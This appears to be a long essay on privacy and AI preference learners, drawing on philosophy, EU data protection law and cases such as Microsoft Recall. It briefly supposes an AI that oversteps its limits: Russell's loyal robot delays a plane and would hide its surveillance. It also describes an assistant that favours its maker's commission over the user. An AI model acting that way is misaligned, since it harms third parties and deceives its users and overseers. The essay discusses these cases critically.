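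A machine that served Harriet alone would avoid this problem but create another. In one of Russell's examples, a loyal robot frees her evening for an anniversary dinner by delaying the UN secretary-general's plane. The same robot could read her colleagues' messages if that helped her. Russell concludes that loyal machines need rules and prohibitions, as people do. He adds that making owners legally liable would not be enough, because the robot would hide what it did. Surveillance is easy to hide, so on his own account the preferences of an assistant's owner cannot protect everyone else.

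### A filter that infers what its user would keep private

Shaikh and colleagues built a working attempt at the reply into their general user model. They call it the Audit module. Before the program turns a new observation into statements about the user, the module retrieves older statements that bear on it. A language model then answers five questions based on contextual integrity:

- Is the user disclosing any new information?
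- What type of data is it?
- Who is its primary subject?
- Who is the recipient?
- Should the data go to that recipient?

In their example, a computer science professor types in a banking password. The program has observed him sharing papers and discussing course materials with colleagues, but never sharing a password. It retrieves its earlier conclusions that he is careful with access credentials and discusses money only with his spouse. The module determines that he is disclosing banking credentials to an AI model that should not have them, and it blocks the observation.

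The module takes its questions from Nissenbaum but infers its norms from one person's past behavior, not from the setting, so it treats privacy as a preference to be learned. It also shows the problem with watching first, because by the time it blocks the password, another model has already transcribed the screen. For protection at that stage, Shaikh and colleagues rely instead on running the models on hardware that the user controls, or that the research team controlled during the study.

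They tested the module with the same 18 people who had exported their email. When judging statements for accuracy, participants could skip one to flag it as a violation of their privacy preferences. They flagged 7 of the full system's 180 statements, or about 4 percent. No statement repeated a credit card number, phone number or address. Participants also read the program's account of what they share and in what settings, and on average rated their agreement with it 6.06 out of 7.

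Shaikh and colleagues compared versions that lacked the search or revision steps, but no version that lacked only the module, so the test doesn't show how many violations the module prevented. Each participant also judged only ten of the full system's statements. At the same rate of flagging, a person would flag about 39 statements in a record of 1,000.

Two participants accounted for five of the seven flags. One was surprised that the program had named friends who appeared in the emails. The module estimates only what the user expects, so it did not consider those friends' wishes. The other was the participant whose phishing email the program had mistaken for evidence of real interests. The program had stated one of its conclusions about those interests with fairly high confidence.

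These last flags were complaints about accuracy as much as privacy, but the error still weakens the reply. Under the third principle, a machine should learn from what a person does, and a phishing email is something someone else did. If strangers can add to the record the module uses to infer what a user would share, they may be able to change what it lets through. Shaikh and colleagues warn that attackers could write messages to manipulate a user's model, and they suggest that the program ask the user to confirm anything that seems out of character.

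Another problem arose in the five-day test of Gumbo, after one participant looked at sensitive topics and discussed them with other people. On that basis, the Audit module treated its inferences about those topics as acceptable to save. The participant said that such a program should meet stricter standards than the context implied, and that users should be able to audit the Audit module.

Bayes' rule supports this participant. Someone who would hate having a program keep notes on her illness may be as likely to tell a friend about it as someone who wouldn't mind, because the program played no part in that choice. Evidence that is equally likely under both hypotheses doesn't change the odds between them, so her telling the friend shows only that she is willing for the friend to know. A program that infers more from this will record things she never agreed to share with a machine.

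### Predicting what a user would allow

One way around this mistake is to learn from decisions people make about machines. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, studied agents that carry out tasks such as booking a flight, for which they may need a name, a date of birth and a credit card number. An agent that asked about each item would lose much of its value as an automatic helper, and people tire of too many requests. The researchers therefore wanted a program that could make these decisions as the user would.

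The researchers had 205 people imagine training a future personal assistant. For each request, such as planning a trip, participants decided whether the assistant could share particular data with particular applications. They could agree or refuse, and either make the decision permanent or have the assistant ask again next time. To predict these decisions, the researchers combined a language model that read a person's earlier decisions with a program that looked for other participants who had decided similarly.

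The combined program predicted 85.1 percent of decisions correctly. Without any of the person's own decisions, it still got 66.9 percent right, and decisions from only one to four earlier requests raised its accuracy by 10.8 percent. These results are the best evidence that a machine need not watch someone's life to learn that she wants privacy.

When the program made only the predictions it was most confident about, its accuracy rose to 94.4 percent, but it left other decisions unmade. In the illustrative example, if errors fall equally on permissions and refusals, an error rate of 14.9 percent puts the chance of objection above the 8.3 percent threshold, so the assistant should still ask. An error rate of 5.6 percent puts it below the threshold, so the assistant would act on its own prediction.

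Asking is also less reliable than the example assumed. Wu and colleagues found that participants often granted too much or too little access, so even a direct answer may not show what someone wants. An answer about one situation also does not carry over to another. *PrivacySIM* (2026), a study of how well language models simulate people's privacy choices, uses the answers Wu and colleagues collected and stresses how much they vary. The same person would share her location with one application and refuse it to another, and few requests got the same answer from everyone. Wu and colleagues emphasize that people were consistent within a given context and often agreed with one another. These descriptions are compatible, and together they mean that a single question cannot cover 100 days of watching unless the assistant does the same sort of thing throughout.

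*Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (2025) gives an example of how specific privacy preferences can be. A user may consider her income more sensitive than her Social Security number when the recipient is a parent, but less sensitive when the recipient is a friend. The researchers built a program that uses a person's past judgments to decide which new requests she would accept, and they argue that such decisions should rest on her preferences rather than general norms.

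They also cite evidence that people's privacy preferences can change when they delegate the decision to an AI agent, which supports the participant who wanted stricter standards for machines. Their own test data did not come from people using agents. They knew of no public data set that followed people's privacy preferences over time, so outside researchers had little way to check whether what an assistant had learned about someone's wishes would still be correct a year later.

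## The view that privacy limits what may be inferred

People who regard privacy as a right think it limits what others may do to Harriet, regardless of how much a machine estimates she values it. They disagree about whether the right covers what others infer about her as well as the facts they collect. Harriet told her booking program three times that she wanted an aisle seat. If the program then guesses that she has a bladder complaint, it has used only information she let it see. Philosophers dispute whether such a guess can wrong her. The answer matters for any preference learner, because its job is to infer things that people have not stated.

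### What a person gives up by disclosing a fact

The dispute goes back to *The Right to Privacy*, a 1975 article by the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. She imagined someone who owns a picture and has a right that others not look at it. She held that he waives this right if he invites people to look, makes them look, or does not mind who looks. In her view he also waives it, without meaning to, if he wants nobody to see the picture but leaves it where a visitor would have to take some trouble to avoid seeing it, or where nobody could tell that it belonged to anyone. Similarly, she held that a passerby who stops to listen to a couple quarrelling loudly beside an open window is not being nice, but violates no right of theirs.

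Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, point out that this reasoning would extend to whatever anyone could work out from the picture, such as which school the owner attended and how happy he was there. They reject the reasoning because they think a person can waive a right only on purpose. Someone who absentmindedly leaves her keys in her car has not given the car away. A visitor who cannot help seeing the picture is excused for seeing it, but he still has a duty not to describe it to others, because he could easily refrain. On their view, people keep their right over whatever they disclose by accident, including facts they did not know anyone could infer from what they disclosed on purpose.

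Rumbold and Wilson's main example is Annabel, a famous actress who wants to keep a rare genetic disorder secret. She donates her DNA to research and agrees to post it online under her name, not realizing that a specialist could find the disorder in it. A researcher named Brian finds it and tells the newspapers. Annabel meant to publish her DNA but not her illness, so they conclude that Brian violated her right to privacy.

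Rumbold and Wilson also discuss Radar, a web app that Samaritans launched in 2014. Samaritans is a charity that runs a suicide-prevention helpline in the United Kingdom and Ireland. The app scanned the public posts of everyone a subscriber followed on Twitter and alerted the subscriber to signs of distress. The charity neither told the people who wrote the posts nor asked their consent, reasoning that because the posts were public, "user privacy is not an issue." Within days critics started a petition accusing the charity of breaching people's privacy, and nine days after the launch it took the app offline for good. Rumbold and Wilson judge that this kind of analysis violates privacy, since most people treat suicidal thoughts as private. They see less wrong with a project they advised, which looked for signs of flu in tweets, because flu carries no stigma and people who tweet about their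 symptoms seem not to mind others knowing.

The anger over Radar shows that many people had not thought of their posts as revealing their state of mind, but it does not settle whether they had a right not to have it inferred. Rumbold and Wilson test their own view with a harder case. Annabel posts nothing online, but she meets Sherlock Holmes at a party, and he deduces her disorder from the stories she tells. Rumbold and Wilson accept that Holmes infringes her right merely by trying to deduce the disorder.

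They soften this conclusion. An infringement can be justified, as when someone works out that his sister has lost her job and tells the family so they can help. Nobody has a duty to avoid a conclusion he cannot help drawing. The right covers only facts that others have reason to think a person wants kept private, so Brian may announce the color of Annabel's eyes. It also does not cover judgments of character, so a program that described Harriet as disorganized would not infringe her privacy, although one participant in the Gumbo test disliked such statements.

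Relying on what others have reason to think creates a problem for people with unusual wishes. An English villager who has never heard of Orthodox Jewish customs might circulate a photograph showing a married Orthodox woman's hair, with no reason to suspect that she would mind. Rumbold and Wilson reply that people should consider whether someone might belong to a minority. Hanin (2022), in *Privacy Rights Forfeiture*, objects that people who have to guess will usually guess what most people want, so their errors will fall mainly on minorities, as they did on the 20 users in every 1,000 whom the assistant watched without asking. Hanin thinks the villager can violate the woman's right without being to blame, and may still owe her a remedy.

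Hanin also takes a position between Thomson's and theirs. He distinguishes waiving a right, which a person usually does willingly, from forfeiting it through carelessness. Someone forfeits a privacy right if she ignores a risk that she knew or should have known about, fails to take reasonable precautions, and would place an unfair burden on others by expecting them to act as if she still had the right. Annabel probably forfeits hers, because anyone who posts her DNA should expect people to find genetic disorders in it. But Hanin thinks that someone who gives up her right over a fact keeps it over inferences from that fact that are sensitive and hard to predict. For example, one study found that the filters people choose for their Instagram photographs can predict signs of depression, which few users could have foreseen.

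By this test Harriet keeps her right. She could not have been expected to know that choosing a seat would reveal medical information, and the only sure way to avoid revealing it would be to stop choosing seats. But as people get used to machines drawing surprising conclusions, fewer conclusions will count as unpredictable, so the test will protect less, even if nobody has agreed to give up that protection.

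### Looking into a safe and predicting its contents

Lauritz Munch, a political philosopher, has tried to strengthen the case against inference. Thomson thought that a man who trains an X-ray device on someone's safe to see what is inside violates the owner's right to privacy. In *Don't Look*, Munch (2021) argues that there is no principled reason to treat a statistical prediction of the same facts differently. He asks whether the leading explanations of why privacy violations are wrong also apply to predictions. Two of these explanations are that others may misuse what they learn and that people have an interest in controlling how they present themselves to others. An accurate prediction raises both concerns, just as the X-ray does.

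The obvious reply is that a prediction gives only a probability, while someone who looks into a safe knows what is there. Suppose, using invented figures, that one traveler in 20 has a bladder complaint, and that travelers with the complaint choose the aisle 95 percent of the time and others 60 percent of the time. If Harriet chooses the aisle three times, the odds that she has the complaint are multiplied by (0.95 ÷ 0.60)³, or about 4, so the probability rises from 5 percent to about 17. If she then looks up a product that people with the complaint are ten times as likely to look up, the probability reaches about 68 percent. No single fact disclosed the complaint, and the prediction is still uncertain.

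Munch argues that privacy can matter even at this stage. He calls this "credal privacy," meaning privacy with respect to how confident others are about a person. An insurer that is 68 percent confident that Harriet is ill might well raise her premium, and if it were wrong, she would pay for an illness she did not have. Munch does not claim that every prediction violates a right, and he accepts that some are justified, just as some police searches are. Where there is no legitimate cause, he thinks there may be a strong case for banning the algorithms.

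The argument's weakness is that it depends on which explanation of the wrong is correct. Thomson suspected that privacy complaints come down to someone using what belongs to another person without permission. X-raying Harriet's safe uses something of hers without permission, but predicting its contents from facts she volunteered does not seem to, so on Thomson's explanation the two cases differ after all.

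### If every step was legitimate

Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, defends the opposite view. Under what he calls the Inference Principle, anyone who obtains information legitimately may draw any inference from it without violating anyone's right to privacy.

In Mainz's first example, Smith tells his friend Tom over the phone that he is on dialysis at home, and sends pictures. Tom, a doctor, knows that people on dialysis have failing kidneys. Smith does not know this and would not want Tom to know about his kidneys. In the second example, Jones often tells his neighbor Tim technical details about his pickup truck. Tim, a data scientist, trains a model on public data, finds that owners of this type of truck are very likely to vote Republican, and has his computer calculate how likely Jones is to do so. Jones does vote Republican, and had hoped to keep this from Tim.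 Mainz holds that neither Tom nor Tim has violated a right, because each obtained his starting information properly and then reasoned correctly.

The principle resembles Robert Nozick's theory of just holdings. Nozick argued in 1974 that any distribution of goods, however unequal, is just if it arose from a just starting point by just steps. Mainz thinks inferred knowledge should be judged in the same way, by how someone acquired it and not by whether the person it concerns would like others to have it.

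He also argues that Rumbold and Wilson's account has strange consequences. Suppose Tim already knew how truck owners vote before Jones moved in, and knew that he could not help inferring Jones's vote if he learned about the truck. On their account, Tim would have some obligation to look away when Jones drove home and to put his fingers in his ears when Jones eagerly began to describe the truck. If Tim did not yet know enough logic to make the inference, he ought to avoid taking a logic course.

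The principle permits fewer inferences than it first seems to. Mainz concedes that companies have gathered much of their personal data illegitimately, and his principle does not justify inferences from such data. He also considers a different Tom, who asks about the dialysis because he knows what it implies, knows that Smith does not, and knows that Smith would object. That Tom may have obtained the facts by deception, in which case the principle does not justify his inference. A company that invites people to connect their email, knowing that it can infer things they have not thought of and would not want it to know, is more like this Tom than the one who heard the news.

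Mainz's comparison to Nozick also proves less than he wants. The principle that legitimate steps lead to a legitimate result helps him only if drawing the inference is itself a legitimate step, which his opponents deny. He also argues that waiving a right over some information waives it over whatever follows from that information. This is plausible in the dialysis case, since anyone with a medical textbook can infer kidney problems from dialysis. But owning a truck does not entail voting Republican. Tim needed data about many other people to connect the two, and Jones had no say over what they disclosed.

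The gap is wider when someone discloses nothing. Facebook has compiled profiles of people who never joined it, using what their friends shared. Mainz thinks that inferring a nonmember's politics from her friends' politics does not in itself violate her privacy, since people constantly make such guesses about one another. If Facebook wrongs her, he says, it does so by using the guess to manipulate her vote or by collecting her friends' address books without her consent. A preference learner would often be in Facebook's position, because Harriet's messages contain a good deal of evidence about her sister.

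### Thoughts, files and machines

Mainz's most persuasive point is that if Tom violates Smith's right merely by drawing a conclusion, then having a thought can violate a right. But most people believe that a man with racist thoughts violates no one's rights until he acts on them. Thomson likewise held that someone can violate a man's privacy by looking or listening, but not "by simply knowing something about him."

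Basu's *A Tale of Two Doctrines* (2021) argues that a belief can itself wrong a person. In an example from a television comedy, a mother is willing to apologize to her grown daughters for disparaging them in an interview, but one daughter answers that the trouble is not what she said but that she believed it. Basu also suggests, though she is not confident of this, that even a true belief can violate privacy, as when someone looks up a person whose private details a stalker has put online and believes what the search turns up. Her general argument is that people depend on one another for their self-respect. That gives Harriet a reason to care what her mother thinks of her, but a much weaker reason to care what a booking program infers about her.

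Mainz denies that his principle depends on the point about thoughts. He notes that Tim's computer did the inferring and Tim only read the result. It would be odd to accuse Tim of violating a right by believing an answer when he has no idea how the computer reached it. But freedom of thought doesn't protect an inference made by a computer, which leaves only the impression that Tim did nothing wrong. That impression comes partly from how little happens in the example. If Tim's program instead listened to every conversation in the driveway, kept a file with the entry "85 percent likely to vote Republican" beside estimates of Jones's health and debts, and used the file to decide which news to show him, Tim's freedom of thought would not justify the file.

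The usual objections to a duty not to infer are also weaker when a program does the inferring. Rumbold and Wilson excuse people for conclusions they cannot help drawing, and Hanin thinks a duty to refrain from certain thoughts would intrude too far into a person's mind. An engineer who leaves illness out of the questions a program may ask does not intrude on anyone's mind. She may not fully prevent the inference, since a large model can pick up a pattern nobody told it to look for, but she has far more control over it than Tim has over noticing a truck.

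Munch's later paper, *Why the NSA didn't diminish your privacy*, offers an account that fits machines better than one about thoughts does. He proposes that every violation of the right to privacy is a form of inquiry, in which someone takes steps toward answering a question about another person. He wanted to explain how the US National Security Agency could violate people's rights by collecting phone and internet records in bulk, even though nobody looked at most of them. On his account, collecting evidence is already part of an inquiry, even if no one finishes it. Buying an X-ray device is not part of one, because the buyer has not begun to gather evidence.

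A general user model collects evidence and draws conclusions from it, so the people who run it have started an inquiry, whether or not the model has thoughts. But Munch presents inquiry only as a necessary condition, so his account does not determine which inquiries are wrong.

It also leaves open whether Harriet has lost any privacy if no human ever reads the file. Munch and Mainz (2023) argue in *To Believe, or Not to Believe* that a person loses privacy when someone else forms a well-grounded belief about her personal matters or perceives them. On this view, Harriet has lost no privacy if the file goes unread, unless the program counts as "someone." Munch can still hold that her right to privacy has been violated, because on his own account that can happen before any privacy is lost.

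Mainz would answer that any wrong involving the file lies in how someone stores or uses it. This is his best defense, since it is hard to name an injury from a file that nobody reads, steals or acts on. But a preference learner infers in order to act. Harriet will seldom know which conclusion led to a suggestion, so if the only rule concerned use, she could rarely tell whether anyone had broken it. The claim that thoughts alone violate no rights protects Tom but not the company that runs the program, which would have to show that it needs the conclusion to help her.

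### Four places to put a limit

Designers can limit what a preference learner collects, infers, remembers or acts on. Harriet's possible bladder complaint illustrates how much each limit would protect her and how much help it would take away.

A limit on collecting protects her most. If the program had never seen her look up the product, its estimate would have stayed at about 17 percent. Nobody can steal a record that does not exist, or later draw an unforeseen conclusion from it. But the limit also removes useful information. The wedding invitation that led Shaikh's assistant to look for a suit was a private message, and a program barred from reading messages would have missed it. How much usefulness is lost depends on how little information an assistant can manage with, which researchers have measured in experiments on minimal data. A limit on collecting also does not restrict what the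 program may infer from the information it still receives.

A limit on inference does less harm when the task does not require the sensitive fact. To book Harriet's seats, the program needs only the odds of 27 to 1 that she prefers the aisle, and knowing about her health would add almost nothing. The limit harms her when she books a six-hour bus journey and the program puts her on a bus without a toilet because it was forbidden to consider why she likes the aisle.

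Such a limit is also hard to enforce, because preferences can reveal the facts behind them. Suppose the program never records that Harriet has an illness, but learns that she likes hotel rooms close to a bathroom, routes with frequent stops and seats near the back of the plane. Anyone who read that list could work out the illness. A designer can stop the program from naming the illness, but to remove the information she would have to stop it from learning the preferences, which it needs in order to help Harriet.

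Limiting memory addresses a different worry, that a passing episode will follow someone for years. Basu (2022), in *The Importance of Forgetting*, argues that people can have a moral duty to forget things about one another. She distinguishes forgetting that leaves no trace from archival forgetting, in which the record survives but is harder to reach, and from siloing, which keeps a fact out of some settings. The general user model's decay is archival because it deletes nothing. If Harriet recovered, the program would gradually stop taking her illness into account, but a thief could still read about it.

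To forget the complaint completely, the program would have to delete both the records and the conclusions. It could reach the same conclusion again from the log of bookings and searches, and if it kept only the conclusion, Harriet would have no evidence to show that it was wrong. But deleting both would mean that she had to explain again what the program had learned, which is the chore its memory was meant to remove.

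The fourth limit applies to what the program does with its conclusions. The program could seat Harriet near the toilets, but it could not mention her health, tell an insurer about it or let it affect a price. Mainz would set the limit here, which preserves most of the program's help. But this does nothing for someone who objects to the program knowing at all, and a hacker could still copy the record, or a court demand it. Harriet would also have to trust the people who enforce the rule. Rumbold and Wilson's rule applies earlier, because it forbids data analysts to acquire, as well as disclose, anything they have reason to think a person wished to keep private.

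### Where European law draws the line

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts organizations at all four points. They must collect personal data for specified purposes and not process the data in ways incompatible with them (purpose limitation). They may process only the data those purposes require (data minimization), and they may not keep data that identify people for longer than the purposes require. The law therefore rejects the Inference Principle for companies, since a firm that obtained a fact properly still may not infer whatever it likes from it. It does not apply to Tom, because it exempts people acting in purely personal or household matters.

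The regulation defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, and its list of examples includes "personal preferences" along with health, interests and behavior. A company that runs a preference learner is therefore profiling its users. It may do so with a lawful basis, such as consent, but it must state a specific purpose, and "finding out what the user wants" is not very specific. In 2013, under the previous law, Europe's data protection authorities gave "improving users' experience" as an example of a purpose that is usually too vague.

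People can also object to profiling. A company that profiles them for direct marketing must stop when they object. If it relies on what the regulation calls legitimate interests, it must stop unless it can show compelling grounds for continuing. The right to object does not apply when the company relies on consent or a contract, although people can withdraw their consent. A separate rule restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, which could include refusing a loan but would not include assigning an aisle seat.

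The strictest rules concern data that reveal a person's health, religion, politics, ethnic origin or sexual orientation. Organizations may not process such data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. In August 2022 the EU's Court of Justice applied these rules to facts that could only be deduced. A Lithuanian anticorruption law required the head of a publicly funded body to declare his private interests, and the country's ethics commission published such declarations online. They named the person's spouse or partner, which allowed readers to infer sexual orientation. The court held that publishing the name counted as processing sensitive data. In October 2024 it applied similar reasoning to customers' online orders for medicines sold only in pharmacies. It treated the orders as health data even though any conclusion about the customer's health was only probable, since the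 customer might have been buying for someone else. The ruling legally protects something close to Munch's credal privacy.

These rulings would apply to much of what an assistant learns about a person. A preference for halal restaurants suggests a religion, and a standing appointment at a clinic suggests an illness. If every preference that might reveal such a fact counts as sensitive, nearly any detailed model of a person will contain sensitive data, and a company would need that person's explicit consent or another exception to keep it.

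People have less power over a company's conclusions about them than over the data they supplied. In 2014 the Court of Justice held that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not itself personal data. In 2017 it held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's paper were personal data, but it interpreted the right to correct data according to the purpose for which the data are held, so a candidate cannot use it to fix wrong answers. *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), by Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, argued that the law protected people poorly against inferences and proposed a new right. It would cover high-risk inferences, which are those that invade privacy, damage a reputation, or are both hard to verify and used in important decisions. Before drawing one, a company would have to show that the data were an acceptable basis for the inference, that the inference was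 relevant to the company's purpose, and that the data and methods were reliable. People could challenge an unreasonable inference afterwards.

The guess that Harriet has a 17 percent chance of a bladder complaint would fail this test if an insurer used it, because it is wrong about five times in six and airline seats are a poor basis for setting premiums. The proposal suits a lender that uses the same model for every applicant. It would be harder to apply to a general user model, whose makers cannot justify each hypothesis in advance and could at most justify or exclude whole kinds of inference. Mainz, by contrast, says that lawmakers who want the law to match morality should probably not extend data protection to inferences from information that a company obtained legitimately.

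European lawmakers have banned some inferences, though they have not enacted a general right to reasonable inferences. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has prohibited systems that infer the emotions of workers or students from their faces, voices or other biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. It also prohibits systems that use such data to sort individuals by race, politics, religion or sexual orientation. Neither ban would stop an assistant from inferring from the wording of a user's emails that she was depressed. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's rules after leaving the EU but loosened them in 2025, when Parliament allowed companies to make more kinds of decisions by machine alone, provided that people can contest them.

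In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR. The proposal keeps the principles of purpose limitation and data minimization, but it would state that companies can rely on legitimate interests when they process personal data to develop or run AI systems. People would get an unconditional right to object to this. Some sensitive data could also remain in an AI system if the company had tried to keep it out. A leaked earlier draft would have reserved special protection for data that directly reveal a sensitive fact, which would have undone the 2022 ruling, but the Commission left that change out of the published version. The European Parliament and the governments of the member states must both approve the proposal before it can become law.

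## The view that the danger lies in who controls the records

One group of critics looks first at who controls the records. They argue that a detailed model of what someone wants gives whoever holds it power over that person, whatever its makers intended. A guess about Harriet's health does her no harm if only she can open the file, but it may cost her money if her insurer can open it too. Data protection law limits the holder's power, but legislators can loosen the law after companies have built the files, and the Commission's proposal would loosen some of it.

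### Other uses for the same model

A model that helps Harriet find what she wants can also help a seller decide how much to charge her. Suppose a quiet hotel room costs $120 and she would pay up to $180 for it. An assistant working for her would use her $180 limit to recognize the room as a bargain that leaves her $60 better off. A hotel that knew her limit could charge her $179, leaving her only $1 better off.

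The model also makes Harriet easier to steer. Suppose she takes the aisle seat about three times in four when two flights are otherwise equal. An airline that wanted to fill one of those flights could offer her an aisle seat on it and a window seat on the other. She would usually pick the flight with the aisle seat, and the airline would not have told her anything false.

People with authority over Harriet could use the model to discipline or punish her. Her manager could learn that she was looking for another job, and a government could list everyone whose reading suggested sympathy with the opposition.

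Shoshana Zuboff, a social psychologist who taught at Harvard Business School, gave the best-known economic version of this argument in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). In her account, Google at first used search records to improve its search engine, which was a fair exchange. It then began to use the records the service did not need, which she calls "behavioral surplus," to predict which advertisements people would click. Companies now sell such predictions, and they also have a motive to influence behavior, because a prediction is most reliable when the seller helps to bring it about. Her examples include Pokémon Go, a phone game whose maker charged businesses for bringing players to them.

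Zuboff's argument doesn't count against every preference learner. A program that used Harriet's records only to book her seats would resemble Google's early search engine, and the trouble would begin when its maker found a second use for them. The writer Cory Doctorow objects that Zuboff believes too much of what companies tell advertisers about their powers of persuasion. He puts more of the blame on monopoly, which leaves people without alternatives. His objection weakens the claim about steering but doesn't affect the pricing example, because the hotel only has to know Harriet's limit, not change her mind.

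Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, makes a more political argument in *Privacy Is Power* (2020). She holds that personal data let companies and governments predict and influence people, and that they can turn this power into money or political advantage. She also stresses that records can outlast the people who made them for good reasons. Dutch officials built a thorough population register for ordinary administration, and the Nazi occupiers used it to find Jews. About three quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands were murdered, compared with about a quarter in France, where officials had not recorded religion in the same way and one official sabotaged the census. Historians also give other reasons for the gap, including differences in how the Germans governed the two countries. But the register would have been dangerous even if it explained only part of the gap.

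A further argument, from the republican tradition in political philosophy, does not depend on anyone misusing the records. Philip Pettit, the tradition's leading modern defender, gives the example of a slave whose kindly master never interferes with him. The slave is still unfree, because he can do as he likes only as long as the master allows it. The historian Quentin Skinner applied this idea to surveillance in 2013, arguing that people lose freedom when an agency has the power to read their emails at will, whether or not it reads them. By the same reasoning, a company that has never misused Harriet's records still has power over her if it can change its terms without her agreement.

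Critics reply that the likelihood of interference is what matters, and that a master who will certainly never interfere takes away very little. For records, that likelihood has to cover every future owner as well as the present one. If the chance that a file reaches someone who will misuse it were 2 percent a year, the chance over 30 years would be about 45 percent. Republicans object only to power that nobody can check. Harriet's neighbor could attack her, but he would have to answer to the police. Outside audits, enforceable rules and an easy way to leave could therefore meet the republican objection even if the recording continued. People who regard privacy as a right against being watched would not accept that remedy.

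In a chapter of *Human Compatible* on the misuse of AI, Russell himself warns that AI could monitor everyone far more thoroughly than the Stasi did, with far fewer staff. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, kept files on most of the country's households. He also expects programs to track what people read and believe to tailor persuasive messages to them. Earlier in the book, he describes how an algorithm that selects posts to maximize clicks can learn to change people's preferences, because people with predictable preferences click more reliably.

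A machine built on his three principles would have no reason to do any of this on its own. But the principles do not restrain its owner, who could copy the preference model and give it to another program with a different goal. A model accurate enough to help Harriet in every part of her life would be more useful to a secret police force than anything in the Stasi's files.

### An assistant that works for two parties

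Most people get their assistants from companies that have their own interests. Suppose one hotel is worth 60 to Harriet after she pays for it and another is worth 52, but the second pays the assistant's maker a commission of 10. An assistant that added the commission to Harriet's benefit would recommend the second hotel, by 62 to 60. She would lose 8 and probably never notice, since the hotel would still suit her quite well.

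Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020), in *AI loyalty*, propose that assistants should owe their users loyalty, as doctors and lawyers do. They call a system loyal to the degree that its designers minimize and disclose conflicts of interest and put the user's interests first. They think such an assistant could be more loyal than a lawyer, because it has no salary or pride to protect. Its maker does have revenue to protect, though, so most of their criteria apply to the design:

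- Designers should remove clear conflicts of interest, such as recommendations that earn the company money.
- If a conflict remains, the system should make it obvious to the user.
- Users or auditors should be able to see what goals the system pursues.
- Users should preferably be able to adjust the balance between price, speed, privacy and other goals.
- Ideally, the system should learn its values from the user's revealed preferences, meaning those that her choices show.

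Aguirre and colleagues think disclosure alone is not enough, because companies would bury the notices in terms of use that nobody reads, or show so many that people would dismiss them all.

Their last criterion brings the loyal assistant close to Russell's. Like Shaikh and colleagues, they expect people to share more with an assistant that has earned their trust. This prediction would worry the critics of power, because the most trustworthy company would end up with the most revealing files. Anyone who later bought the company, hacked it or took it to court would gain more than from a company that people had been careful with.

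Making loyalty a legal duty would help. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, argues that companies holding personal data should be "information fiduciaries," with duties of care and loyalty to the people whose data they hold. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that directors also owe loyalty to shareholders, who profit when the company exploits the data. Defenders answer that a statute could put users first, just as doctors owe duties to patients even when they work for a for-profit hospital. The objection is strongest against companies that make their money from targeted advertising. Companies that charge subscriptions have less reason to exploit their users' data, though they still gain if users find it hard to leave.

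In 2019, Wade Roush asked for more practical protections in Scientific American's *Virtual Assistants Are Getting Smarter All the Time*. He wanted conversations encrypted so that even the companies couldn't read them, and deleted automatically after a short time. He assumed that the assistants' intelligence would inevitably run on the servers of a few large firms. Microsoft later built an assistant feature that runs on the user's own computer, and its history is a good test of how much running locally solves the problem.

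### Microsoft Recall

Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024 for its new Copilot+ PCs, which have a chip for running AI. Recall takes a snapshot of the screen every few seconds and lets the user search the snapshots in ordinary language. Microsoft said that the snapshots would stay on the user's computer, so the company would have no record of what anyone did.

Security researchers soon showed that other people could get the file. The early version left passwords and financial information in unsecured text files, according to ITPro's *Third time lucky?*, and Microsoft postponed the release twice. When it offered Recall to owners of Copilot+ PCs in April 2025, the feature was off unless the user turned it on. Microsoft had encrypted the snapshots and required a face scan, fingerprint or PIN to open them. Microsoft's *Manage Recall*, a guide for organizations, states that neither Microsoft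 nor an employer's IT administrators can view the snapshots.

Recall also has a filter that is supposed to skip passwords, card numbers and similar details. The filter failed "in many cases" when The Register, a technology news site, tested it in 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *Microsoft's Windows Recall is reportedly still capturing passwords and Social Security numbers* (2025). The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster* reports that in one test the filter left out a bank's account and routing numbers but recorded the balance and deposits. The balance might be more useful than the account number to someone planning to rob or blackmail the account's owner.

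Alexander Hagenah, a security researcher in Zürich who had broken into the original version of Recall, broke into the new one in 2026. His tool waits until the user has unlocked Recall, then takes the pictures and text from the program that displays them, so it doesn't need to break the encryption or have administrator rights. iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* reports that he sent Microsoft the details on March 6 and that Microsoft closed the case on April 3, concluding that the behavior was within Recall's documented security design because the attacker must already be running software as the logged-in user.

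Microsoft has a point, because malicious software with that much access could also copy the user's documents. But the user chose to keep those documents, and Recall adds whatever she only looked at, so the same break-in now yields a much fuller record of her life. The University of Pennsylvania's security office told its administrators to disable the feature, and The BL:UF quotes the office calling the risk "substantial and unacceptable."

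Recall is still optional, and fewer than one in ten Windows 11 computers can run it. In October 2026 TechRadar's *Literally never in my life wanted a tool like Recall* described Context Vault, a separate app Microsoft was testing that stores only what users add by hand. But Microsoft apparently plans to extend Recall, which records automatically, to more users after making some changes, according to *Windows 11* (2026), a German news item from November.

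Microsoft has given up access to the snapshots but still writes the software that takes them. *Manage Recall* says that any future option to share data would require the user's informed and explicit action. A republican would reply that Harriet has only Microsoft's word for this, unless a law or contract stops the company from changing its policy.

### Recording employees to train AI agents

Users can turn Recall off, but Meta's US employees could not refuse the software that the company began installing on their computers in April 2026. According to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), the software, called the Model Capability Initiative, logged mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work applications and took occasional screenshots. Meta wanted its AI agents to learn routine skills, such as choosing from a dropdown menu.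 Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, told staff that models "learn from watching really smart people do things," which is close to Russell's third principle applied to office work.

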